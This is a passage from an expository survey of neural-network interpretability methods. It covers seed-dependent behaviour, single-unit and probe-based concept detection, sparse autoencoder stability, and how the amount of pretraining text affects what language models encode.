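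### Equal loss, different behaviour

Swapped and rotated networks behave identically on every input. Training can also produce networks that predict equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar loss on data like the training data. If the procedure selects only by that loss, which of these models it returns is arbitrary, and seemingly minor details such as the random seed can determine how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

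McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, training each further on labelled examples to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues tested them on MNLI, the standard dataset for this task, and on HANS, which tests whether a model uses syntax or relies on shortcuts such as shared words. The HANS rows below show cases in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second but does not imply it.

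| Test | Example | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Varied sentence pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| HANS, passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% |

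Random guessing would score 50% on HANS. Some copies of the model had evidently learned to use word order when judging the swapped sentences, while others almost always accepted the false implication. All the copies failed on passives, so the seed affected some constructions far more than others.

All the fine-tuned copies in this experiment started from the same pretrained BERT weights, so the results don't show whether a newly pretrained BERT would contain different units. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary more. D'Amour and colleagues later pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times. Accuracy on the main MNLI test set stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but results on harder tests depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

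An F statistic compared the variation between the five pretrained models with the variation among fine-tunings of the same model. It should be near 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect, but it was 4.95 on HANS and 25.11 on a test with spelling errors. With 20 fine-tunings per model, these values imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about 16% of the variance on HANS and about 55% on the spelling test, though these are rough estimates because there were only five pretrained models.

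Neither study measured units. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the activations of McCoy and colleagues' models and concluded that the models build similar features in the early layers and differ only in the final ones. A seed may therefore change how a model uses a concept without changing the units that encode it. To find out whether the units change, researchers have to train language models from scratch several times and examine the units in each one.

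### Number and gender units in recurrent networks

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, began with a single two-layer LSTM, with 650 units per layer, trained on English Wikipedia. They gave it sentence openings such as "the boys near the car" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets". They then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, fixing its activation at zero while the model ran. This removes the unit from the model itself, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment unit removed it only from a classifier's inputs.

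Removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, and removing unit 988 cut it from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Removing any other single unit did not consistently bring accuracy on such difficult sentences down to around chance. Units 776 and 988 both stored the subject's number and kept it unchanged past the noun in between. Ten other units also encoded number, but they switched to the number of each new noun, so they could help only when subject and verb were close together.

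Lakretz and colleagues also looked for units that track syntax, by training a regression to predict how many phrases are open at each word. One of the units they found, unit 1150, was active from the subject to the verb, and its activity then dropped sharply. Its exceptionally strong connections to the number units pushed their forget gates open and their input gates shut, so the number units kept their contents until the verb arrived. Chance may decide which three units take these roles, but the network also needs the right connections between them. An account based only on each unit's initial overlap with a concept leaves out these connections.

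The 2019 paper's only check on other trained models is a footnote, which states that the key findings also held with other seeds and other hyperparameters but gives no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues reported figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They took an existing Italian model and trained 19 more on the same 80 million words with the same hyperparameters, changing only the initial weights. In all 20 models, ablating fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun.

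In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit stored number in the same way as in the English model, but how it represented number varied. In seven models, a single unit encoded both values, one with positive activation and the other with negative. In the other twelve, the unit specialised in one value, as in the English model. Only the initial weights differed between the 19 retrained models, so this variation must have been due to chance.

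Other properties were the same in every Italian run. Without their number units, all 20 models defaulted to the singular, and all did better on singular subjects followed by plural nouns than on the reverse. The English model had the opposite weakness, probably because, as Lakretz and colleagues suggested, the English plural verb form is also the infinitive and therefore more frequent. Whether the default is singular or plural seems to depend on the language of the training text rather than the seed.

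Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, ran a similar test on French gender. They trained eight LSTMs of the same size on French Wikipedia with different seeds. Five used separate weights for reading and predicting words, and three used the same weights for both. They ablated each unit and checked whether the model still preferred "bleue" to "bleu" after a feminine noun such as "la robe". In each model, they found one to five units whose ablation seriously disrupted agreement, by more than 40% in some constructions.

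The units' indices and roles differed between runs. Some models had one gender unit for singular nouns and another for plural nouns, while others had one for both. Three seeds appear twice in the study, once with separate weights and once with shared weights, and their indices differ between the two runs. Seed 528, for example, produced gender units 870 and 1098 with separate weights and unit 1174 with shared weights.

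The French result partly supports each view. If chance decided whether a gender unit appears at all, some runs should lack one, but all eight had one. This is modest evidence on its own, because all eight would still have one about 5% of the time if only 69% of runs produced such a unit. All 20 Italian models had number units, and the corresponding figure for them is 86%. Training therefore seems to produce specialised units reliably for these two concepts in this kind of network. This supports the view that the prediction task favours such units, although none of these experiments varied the amount of text.

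The units vary in number and role, which supports a narrower claim about chance and can greatly affect the results of a single-unit probe. On a test set split equally between singular and plural nouns, a unit that distinguishes masculine from feminine perfectly for singular nouns but not at all for plural ones would score 75%, while a unit that works for both would score 100%. Two models that handle French gender equally well could therefore differ by 25 points in the accuracy of their best unit.

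Some of the variation in number may come from how the units are counted. The abstract of Sukumaran and colleagues' paper gives one to five units per model, but the paper's table lists only one to three, some of which track syntax rather than gender. For the run they analysed most closely, the table lists three units, while their plots mark about ten whose removal caused an unusually large drop in at least one construction. A stricter or looser threshold would give a different count for the same trained model.

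## The view that the probe creates much of the difference

A researcher who changes the classifier, its settings or its labelled examples can get a different score, ranking of units or count of concept-aligned units from the same frozen model. On this view, many reported differences between models also come from such changes to the probe, and two studies may disagree about where a model encodes a concept only because they used different probes.

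### Control tasks and selectivity

A part-of-speech probe might score well by working out from the activations which word it is looking at and memorising that "equipment" is a noun. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task that they could solve only by memorising words. They drew a random tag C(v) for each distinct word v, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and relabelled every sentence x₁, …, x_T as

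C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

A word therefore has the same arbitrary tag wherever it occurs. They called this a control task and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control labels more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. The difference matters because if every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new text, so even a probe that memorises words would look selective.

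Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its word representations. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

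The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one can also memorise most of the arbitrary ones. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). A probe's accuracy alone can't rule out that it memorised the real task, though low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

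Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two representations. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer and uses their identities to predict their part-of-speech tags. The same could happen with two training runs. If one model's activations preserve word identity more clearly, a probe may score higher on that model even though the model encodes parts of speech no better.

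*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, when in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study therefore questioned the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. The model's activations contain word identity, so they contribute to control accuracy too.

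A control task is also useful only if it preserves the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would still work after being patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

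### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to learn the labels from the activations. It imagines a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. If both use the same probe, sending a label y takes −log₂ p(y | h) bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to y given activation vector h. A label that the probe predicts correctly and confidently takes almost no bits, whereas sending one of K possible labels without any prediction takes log₂ K bits.

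The receiver does not have the fitted probe at the start, so the two build it up together. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without predictions, and both fit a probe to them. They use this probe to encode the next block of labels, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. With block ends t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

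where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, and later ones grew roughly by doubling. The codelength L is short if the probe predicts well after few examples. They also tried a code that explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it led to the same conclusions.

Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on arbitrary control tags, as if the layer encoded the control tags better. But the codelengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags, so the control tags were much harder to learn. Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of them, but codelength was shorter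 for the real tags in all ten.

The probe's random seed also affected accuracy. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The first layer was clearly better by codelength with all five seeds, whereas the second was better by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Codelength measures how easily a probe can learn the labels, and selectivity measures how far the probe's accuracy exceeds what it can achieve by memorising words. A claim that one model encodes a concept better than another therefore needs to state the measure.

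Neither measure shows whether a single unit carries the concept, because a full probe can undo a rotation, as in the worked example above. To find concept-aligned units, researchers have to rank individual units.

### Why rankings of units disagree

Researchers commonly rank units by their weight in a full probe, by their accuracy in a single-unit probe, or by how much performance drops when they ablate the unit. These methods can produce different rankings even in very simple cases.

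Suppose two units always have the same activation and both track a concept closely. A full probe can divide the total weight it needs, w, between them in any way. An L2 penalty is smallest when the split is equal, since (w/2)² + (w/2)² is half of w². Each unit then has a weight of w/2 and may rank below a less informative unit that has no duplicate. An L1 penalty is the same for every split between positive weights, so if the units are nearly but not exactly identical, small accidents of the labelled data determine which one receives most of the weight. In a single-unit probe, both would rank near the top. If a researcher instead ranks units by how much accuracy falls when each is removed and the probe is refitted, both would rank near the bottom, because the other unit prevents any fall. The sentiment unit is a real example, because it classified reviews well alone but Donnelly and Roegiest's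 classifiers hardly needed it.

A unit can also have a large weight without tracking the concept. Suppose one unit's activation is c + e, where c is the concept and e is noise, and another unit's activation is e. The second unit alone predicts the concept no better than chance. But subtracting it from the first leaves c, so a full probe gives both units weights of the same size.

The penalties affect the ranking, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing them. Durrani and colleagues chose the penalty strengths λ₁ and λ₂ that gave the highest value of

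S = 0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_free − A_pen)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top-ranked or bottom-ranked 20% of units. A_free is its accuracy without penalties, and A_pen is its accuracy with them. The rule therefore favours penalties that make the ranking look informative, as long as they reduce accuracy only slightly.

How much the ranking mattered depended on the task. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, the probe scored 90.16% with the top fifth of units and 28.45% with a random fifth. For labels that describe a word's syntactic role in detail, the scores were 75.13% and 71.11%, so choosing units by rank helped little. The number of units a task seemed to need also depended on how much accuracy Durrani and colleagues were willing to lose. For the syntactic labels, they needed 1,500 units when they allowed a loss of about half a point and 698 when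 they allowed about two points. A count of the units a model uses for syntax is therefore incomplete without the accuracy loss allowed.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the common practice of evaluating a ranking with the same probe that produced it. A good probe may do well even with poorly chosen units, so this practice confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. They also showed that the units that encode a concept are not necessarily those the model uses. Ranking units by probe weights can therefore give different results from ranking them by the effect of ablating them in the model, even if neither ranking is wrong.

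### How labelled data changes the selection

With few labelled examples, chance can easily reverse the order of two units. If their true accuracies are 90% and 88% and their errors are independent, the worse unit will score higher in about a third of tests with 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, this happens about 8% of the time. A ranking of thousands of units contains many such close pairs.

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, studied models that can repeat a spoken sentence with a different emotion. They selected the 0.5% of units that ranked highest for each emotion and amplified them to see whether the emotion became more frequent in the output. The effects were weak or inconsistent when they selected units from only 10 successful examples per emotion, and became clearer with 20 or 50.

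The results also depended on how units were ranked. One method chose units that were active much more often for one emotion than for any other. In one model, amplifying these units raised the rate at which an automatic judge recognised the intended emotion by 4.27 percentage points. Another method chose the units that were simply active most often for an emotion, and amplifying those lowered the rate by 2.15 points.

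Zhao and colleagues also changed who decided which examples counted as successful. Units selected from examples approved by human listeners overlapped by only about 21% with units selected from examples approved by a classifier, compared with 0.5% for two random selections of this size. Although most of the individual units differed, the two sets came from similar layers, and amplifying them had similar effects.

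Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, selected units that responded mainly to one of twelve social values, such as patriotism or equality. They varied the amount of text used to select the units and measured how switching those units off changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas. A combined score for the strength and specificity of these effects fell and then rose as the amount of text grew. Both studies show that the amount of labelled data changes the effect of the selected units, but neither reports how much the sets selected from different amounts of data overlapped.

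### The best of many useless units

Even if no unit in a layer encodes a concept, the best of them will look somewhat accurate. Take 4,096 units that are useless and independent, and test each on n examples, half positive and half negative. Each unit's accuracy then behaves like the share of heads in n coin tosses, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 50%/√n. The highest of N such scores lies on average about z_N standard deviations above the mean, so the expected accuracy of the best unit is about

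50% + z_N × 50%/√n

For 4,096 units, z_N is about 3.6. The best useless unit then scores about 56% with 1,000 examples, where the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and about 68% with 100 examples, where the standard deviation is 5 points. Because z_N grows slowly with the number of units, wider models get higher scores from selection alone.

| Number of useless units | Best score, 100 examples | Best score, 1,000 examples | Best score, 10,000 examples |
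|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 65% | 54.8% | 51.5% |
| 4,096 | 68% | 55.7% | 51.8% |
| 65,536 | 71% | 56.8% | 52.1% |

Real units are correlated, so they offer fewer independent opportunities for a high score by chance, which reduces the effect of selection. Choosing the threshold on the same examples increases it. Selection cannot explain a score like the sentiment unit's 92%, but it could explain a unit that scores 65% on 100 examples. Selection could also create a small false advantage for a wide model over a narrow one.

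The first remedy is to choose the unit on one set of examples and score it on another. A useless unit that won by luck will then score 50% on average. However, researchers often try several layers, thresholds or ranking methods and report the best result. If they compare these on the held-out examples, the selection effect returns. To allow for this, a researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search and record the best score. Doing this many times shows how high a score the search tends to produce when there is nothing to find. The researcher can then require the real score to exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

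### Untrained models as a baseline

Shuffled labels do not remove every advantage of a wider model. Even an untrained network's activations depend on the words it receives, so some of its units will by chance respond more to positive words than to negative ones, including on held-out examples. If the true accuracies of untrained units were spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 512 would have a true accuracy of about 56.1% and the best of 4,096 about 57.2%. A researcher can measure this advantage by running the same search on an untrained network of the same width.

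Full probes can do surprisingly well on networks with random weights. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word representations but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe scored 91.3% on the word representations alone, 95.7% on the random layers above them and 97.8% on ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers therefore provided 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained layer added. Random layers mix information about neighbouring words into each activation, and the probe can use that information even though the mixing was not learned. The difference between random and trained layers was larger in codelength, at 294 kilobits for the random layers and 192 for the trained first layer.

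Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a similar problem with a different method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). These metrics typically measure how well a language model's short description of a feature predicts where the feature will be active. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and a random transformer can have such features because its activations still depend on the input words. A high score therefore does not show that training produced the feature.

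### Sparse autoencoders as instruments

Researchers increasingly look for concepts with sparse autoencoders instead of inspecting units directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs h from them:

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + a

In the classic version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct h accurately from few active features. The TopK version keeps only the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training uses no labels. The autoencoder starts from random weights, so its features can depend on the seed even if the language model never changes.

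Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on several language models. In one case they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on activations from a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. The autoencoders differed only in their random seeds, but they shared just 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

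With a very small dictionary, though, most features can recur when the autoencoder is retrained. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times on activations from a model that reasons step by step. They compared pairs of autoencoders by calculating the cosine similarity between every feature of one and every feature of the other. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximize the total similarity, and a pair counted as a match if its cosine was above 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 features matched (93.3%).

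A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched features can still differ considerably. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The one-to-one rule also affects the count. If one autoencoder has a single feature for dogs and another has separate features for large and small dogs, at most one of those two can match it.

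Venhoff and colleagues followed Paulo and Belrose's protocol and noted that the earlier work had also found more shared features with smaller dictionaries and smaller models. But the gap between 30% and 93.3% can't be attributed to dictionary size alone, because the two experiments also differ in the language model and the data. Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over whole sentences, which removes much of the detail about individual words.

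Features that fail to match may still represent something reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an autoencoder trained with another seed. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms. The unstable features nevertheless fell within regions of activation space that reappeared across seeds. Only the axes within each region differed between autoencoders, much as a rotation can spread a concept over different units.

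*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data, warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee the same features. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two language models and finds 30% of the features in both, two autoencoders trained on a single model could have shown the same overlap. She needs to measure that single-model overlap before she can attribute any of the mismatch to the language models.

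### Comparing models with the same probe

Defenders of probing can reply that a probe need not be perfect to compare models, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. If a researcher keeps the probe and its labelled data fixed, any difference in scores must come from the models.

This works if the probe's error is about the same for both models, but it may not be. The same linear probe could memorise words more easily from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the same search finds higher-scoring useless units in a wide layer than in a narrow one. The researcher therefore has to run the control task and the shuffled search on each model separately. She also has to refit the probe with different seeds and samples of labelled data to see how much its results vary when the model stays the same. The small difference in accuracy between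 ELMo's two layers fails this test because it changed sign with the probe seed.

Other differences are much harder to attribute to the probe. Lakretz and colleagues applied the same ablation test to all their Italian models, but the most important unit encoded both singular and plural in some models and only one of them in others. Ablation doesn't involve fitting a classifier, so no probe seed or penalty could have produced this difference.

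## Does more training text add concepts or encode them better?

When two models still differ after a researcher has controlled for the probe, the amount of training text may be the reason. More text could add concepts the model did not encode before, or change how it encodes a concept it already had, for example by gathering it into a single unit. A full probe can detect an added concept, but it may score the same before and after a concept moves into one unit, as in the worked example above. Most of the evidence on training-set size comes from full probes, so it mainly concerns whether more text adds concepts.

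### Three ways to vary the text

Training on more distinct text usually means more weight updates, so what an experiment can show depends on its design. A researcher comparing 1 billion with 10 billion tokens of distinct text, in batches of 1 million tokens, can choose from three designs.

| Design | Updates with 1 billion distinct tokens | Updates with 10 billion distinct tokens | What changes along with distinct text |
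|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of passes (here one) | 1,000 | 10,000 | Tokens seen and updates |
| Fixed tokens seen (here 10 billion) | 10,000, in ten passes | 10,000, in one pass | Repetition |
| Checkpoints of a single run | 1,000 | 10,000 | Tokens seen, updates and the stage of the learning-rate schedule |

Fixing the number of passes matches what developers usually do when they get more text. It can show that more text and more updates together produce a concept, but not which was responsible. Fixing the number of tokens seen removes the difference in updates, so it best isolates the effect of distinct text, but a model trained on many passes over the smaller set may memorize it.

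Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The developers of some models, such as Pythia and OLMo, have published theirs, so researchers can study them without training new models. All checkpoints of a run start from the same initial weights, so unit 17 at one checkpoint is the same unit at the next, and a researcher can follow it without matching units between models. However, a checkpoint after 1 billion tokens differs from a finished model trained on 1 billion tokens, because the learning rate is usually still high at the checkpoint, whereas a finished run has normally lowered it. A single run also has only one training seed, so its checkpoints can't show how much results vary between seeds.

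### The MiniBERTas

The main controlled evidence comes from twelve models called the MiniBERTas. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained each model on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. All twelve are versions of RoBERTa, which, like BERT, learns to fill in hidden words. The training text was whole Wikipedia articles and self-published books, in about the same proportions at every size.

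Warstadt and colleagues trained 25 models on each of the three smaller sets and 10 on the largest. For each run, they randomly drew the model size, maximum number of updates and batch size from a chosen range. They selected three models per set, all of the same size, with the lowest perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average prediction loss in bits, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

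| Training words | Parameters | Maximum updates × batch size (perplexity) of the three selected models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | 10,000 × 512 (134.18); 31,000 × 512 (139.39); 100,000 × 512 (153.38) |
| 10 million | 125 million | 10,000 × 512 (10.78); 10,000 × 1,024 (11.31); 31,000 × 512 (11.58) |
| 100 million | 125 million | 31,000 × 1,024 (4.61); 100,000 × 512 (4.99); 31,000 × 512 (5.02) |
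| 1 billion | 125 million | 31,000 × 4,096 (3.84); 100,000 × 512 (3.93); 31,000 × 1,024 (4.25) |

The models trained on 1 million words have 6 layers and the rest have 12, so any gain between 1 and 10 million words may partly come from the larger network. The three models at each training-set size also differ in hyperparameters, so the spread among them does not measure the effect of the training seed alone. Because Warstadt and colleagues kept only the best models, that spread is probably smaller than it would be across all their runs.

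The MiniBERTas follow none of the three designs exactly, because Warstadt and colleagues stopped a run early if it went 100 million tokens without improving. That waiting period is about 70 to 100 passes over the smallest training set, but less than a tenth of a pass over the largest.

A few of the selected models nevertheless share a batch size and a maximum number of updates. With 31,000 updates and a batch size of 512, ten times as much text lowers perplexity from 11.58 to 5.02, a reduction of log₂(11.58/5.02), or about 1.2 bits per predicted token. Going from 100 million to 1 billion words lowers the loss by about 0.35 bits per token in the pair with 100,000 updates and 0.12 bits in the pair with 31,000 updates and a batch size of 1,024. More distinct text therefore seems to improve prediction even with a similar number of updates, though by much less above 100 million words. Early stopping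 may have shortened some of these runs, so the pairs are only approximately matched.

### Learning curves for different tests

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran four kinds of test on the MiniBERTas. They also tested the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies of it. They probed the models on ten tasks, such as naming a word's part of speech, finding which words depend on each other grammatically, and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. They also measured codelength on these tasks.

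The other two tests, BLiMP and SuperGLUE, do not involve probing. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models for these tasks.

| Test | Where most of the improvement occurs |
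|---|---|
| Probes for syntax | 90% of it by about 10 million words |
| Probes for meaning | Mostly before 100 million words, with a slight rise afterwards |
| Probe for common sense | Between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
| Codelength | Mostly before 100 million words, earlier for syntax |
| BLiMP | Between 1 million and 100 million words |
| SuperGLUE | Fastest above 1 billion words on most tasks, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

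Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that 10 to 100 million words are enough for RoBERTa to encode most of the syntactic and semantic features they tested. They kept this conclusion in the published 2021 version, which adds a fifth kind of test, for knowledge. An earlier study cited in the 2020 version similarly found large gains in subject-verb agreement up to 10 million words and few between 10 and 80 million.

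The percentages come from smooth curves through a few points. For the probing tests, Zhang and colleagues rescaled each task so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1, and fitted a logistic function of the logarithm of the number of words:

score(x) = 1/(1 + (x₀/x)^k)

Here x₀ is the amount of text at which the score reaches one half, and k controls how steep the curve is. Averaged over all probing tasks, the curve was steepest around 1 million words and passed 90% before 20 million. If x₀ is 1 million words and the curve reaches 90% at 20 million, k is about 0.73 and the curve reaches 97% at 100 million. No model was trained on 20 million words, so the 20 million figure is an interpolation. A score of 1 means that a model performed as well as the best model tested, not necessarily that it performed well.

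The results at 30 billion words are harder to compare with the rest. RoBERTa's developers added news and web pages to the books and encyclopedia articles, so the kind of text changed as well as the amount. The number of updates may also explain part of the late rise on SuperGLUE. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on Google's T5 model that held the number of tokens seen at 34 billion and varied the distinct text from about 8 million to 34 billion words. Models trained on around 500 million distinct words did about as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion, even though their text was repeated some 50 to 70 times. Zhang and colleagues inferred that, within reasonable limits, the amount of distinct text might matter less than the number of updates.

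The kind of text can matter more than the amount. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models with 8 million parameters trained on 30 million words of speech to children can do as well on syntax as standard models with over 10 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much training text. A model may learn basic syntax efficiently from simple sentences about everyday things, but it would presumably learn little about product reviews from them.

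None of these tests measures how many units encode a concept. The probes were small neural networks that took a weighted mix of all the model's layers as input and could use every unit. The curves show that syntactic information becomes available early, but a concept could have moved from sixteen units into one after 100 million words of training text without changing the curves.

### Differences between models with the same amount of text

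Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, examined the twelve models one by one. They used a structural probe, which looks for a sentence's syntax tree in the distances between its word vectors. The probe learns a matrix B so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' activation vectors. Its score is the percentage of links in the correct tree that can be recovered from these distances.

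| Training words | Links recovered by each model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 55.8%, 55.8%, 57.0% | 56.2% |
| 10 million | 60.1%, 61.5%, 62.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 million | 68.5%, 69.4%, 70.0% | 69.3% |
| 1 billion | 70.8%, 72.9%, 77.2% | 73.6% |

Every model did better than every model trained on less text. But the three models trained on 1 billion words differ by up to 6.5 points, which is more than the 4.4-point gap between the averages for 100 million and 1 billion words. A researcher who trained one model at each of these two sizes could have measured a gain as small as 0.7 points or as large as 8.8.

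The best and worst of the three largest-data models differ by only 0.09 in perplexity, and Pérez-Mayos and colleagues attributed the gap to hyperparameters. One was trained with a batch size of 4,096 and the other with 512. But without repeated runs at each setting, the training seed could also have caused the gap.

Part of the increase at the lower end, from 56.2% to 61.2%, may also come from model size and the choice of layer. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues probed layer 7 of every model, but the models trained on 1 million words have only six layers, so their "layer 7" must be the output of the last layer, with the input vectors counted as layer 1. In the 12-layer models, layer 7 is near the middle, where earlier work had found most of the syntax.

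More training text did not always help when Pérez-Mayos and colleagues tested syntax without a probe. They used six groups of tests to check whether models gave higher probabilities to grammatical continuations. The models trained on 1 billion words scored highest in three groups, but they did surprisingly badly at telling main clauses from subordinate ones, where models trained on 10 and 100 million words clearly beat them. One model trained on 100 million words had a higher overall average than any trained on 1 billion, and was 15 points ahead of another model trained on 100 million.

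These tests require a model to predict each word from the words before it, whereas RoBERTa learns to use context from both sides. This mismatch may explain some of the irregular results. BLiMP, which lets the model use the whole sentence, produced smoother curves.

### Encoding a feature and preferring it

A model can encode a concept and still rely on something simpler. Warstadt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on ambiguous examples. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while every negative sentence had neither. A classifier could therefore label every sentence correctly using either the grammatical feature (the verb form) or the surface feature (the presence of "the"). They then tested each classifier on sentences that had only one of the two features, and scored it from −1, for always following the surface feature,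 to 1, for always following the grammatical one. The full set of 20 tasks paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

They first fine-tuned each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks to check that it could learn each feature. Most models scored close to the maximum, even those trained on little text. But models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two features: whether a sentence contains an adjective, and whether it has a construction like "Sue is eager to sleep".

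On the ambiguous tasks, all the MiniBERTas mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the original RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words, regularly used the grammatical feature, and it still often used the surface one. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the ambiguous examples with ones that only the grammatical feature could explain. Models trained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical feature when this share rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Models trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on 1 million never switched completely.

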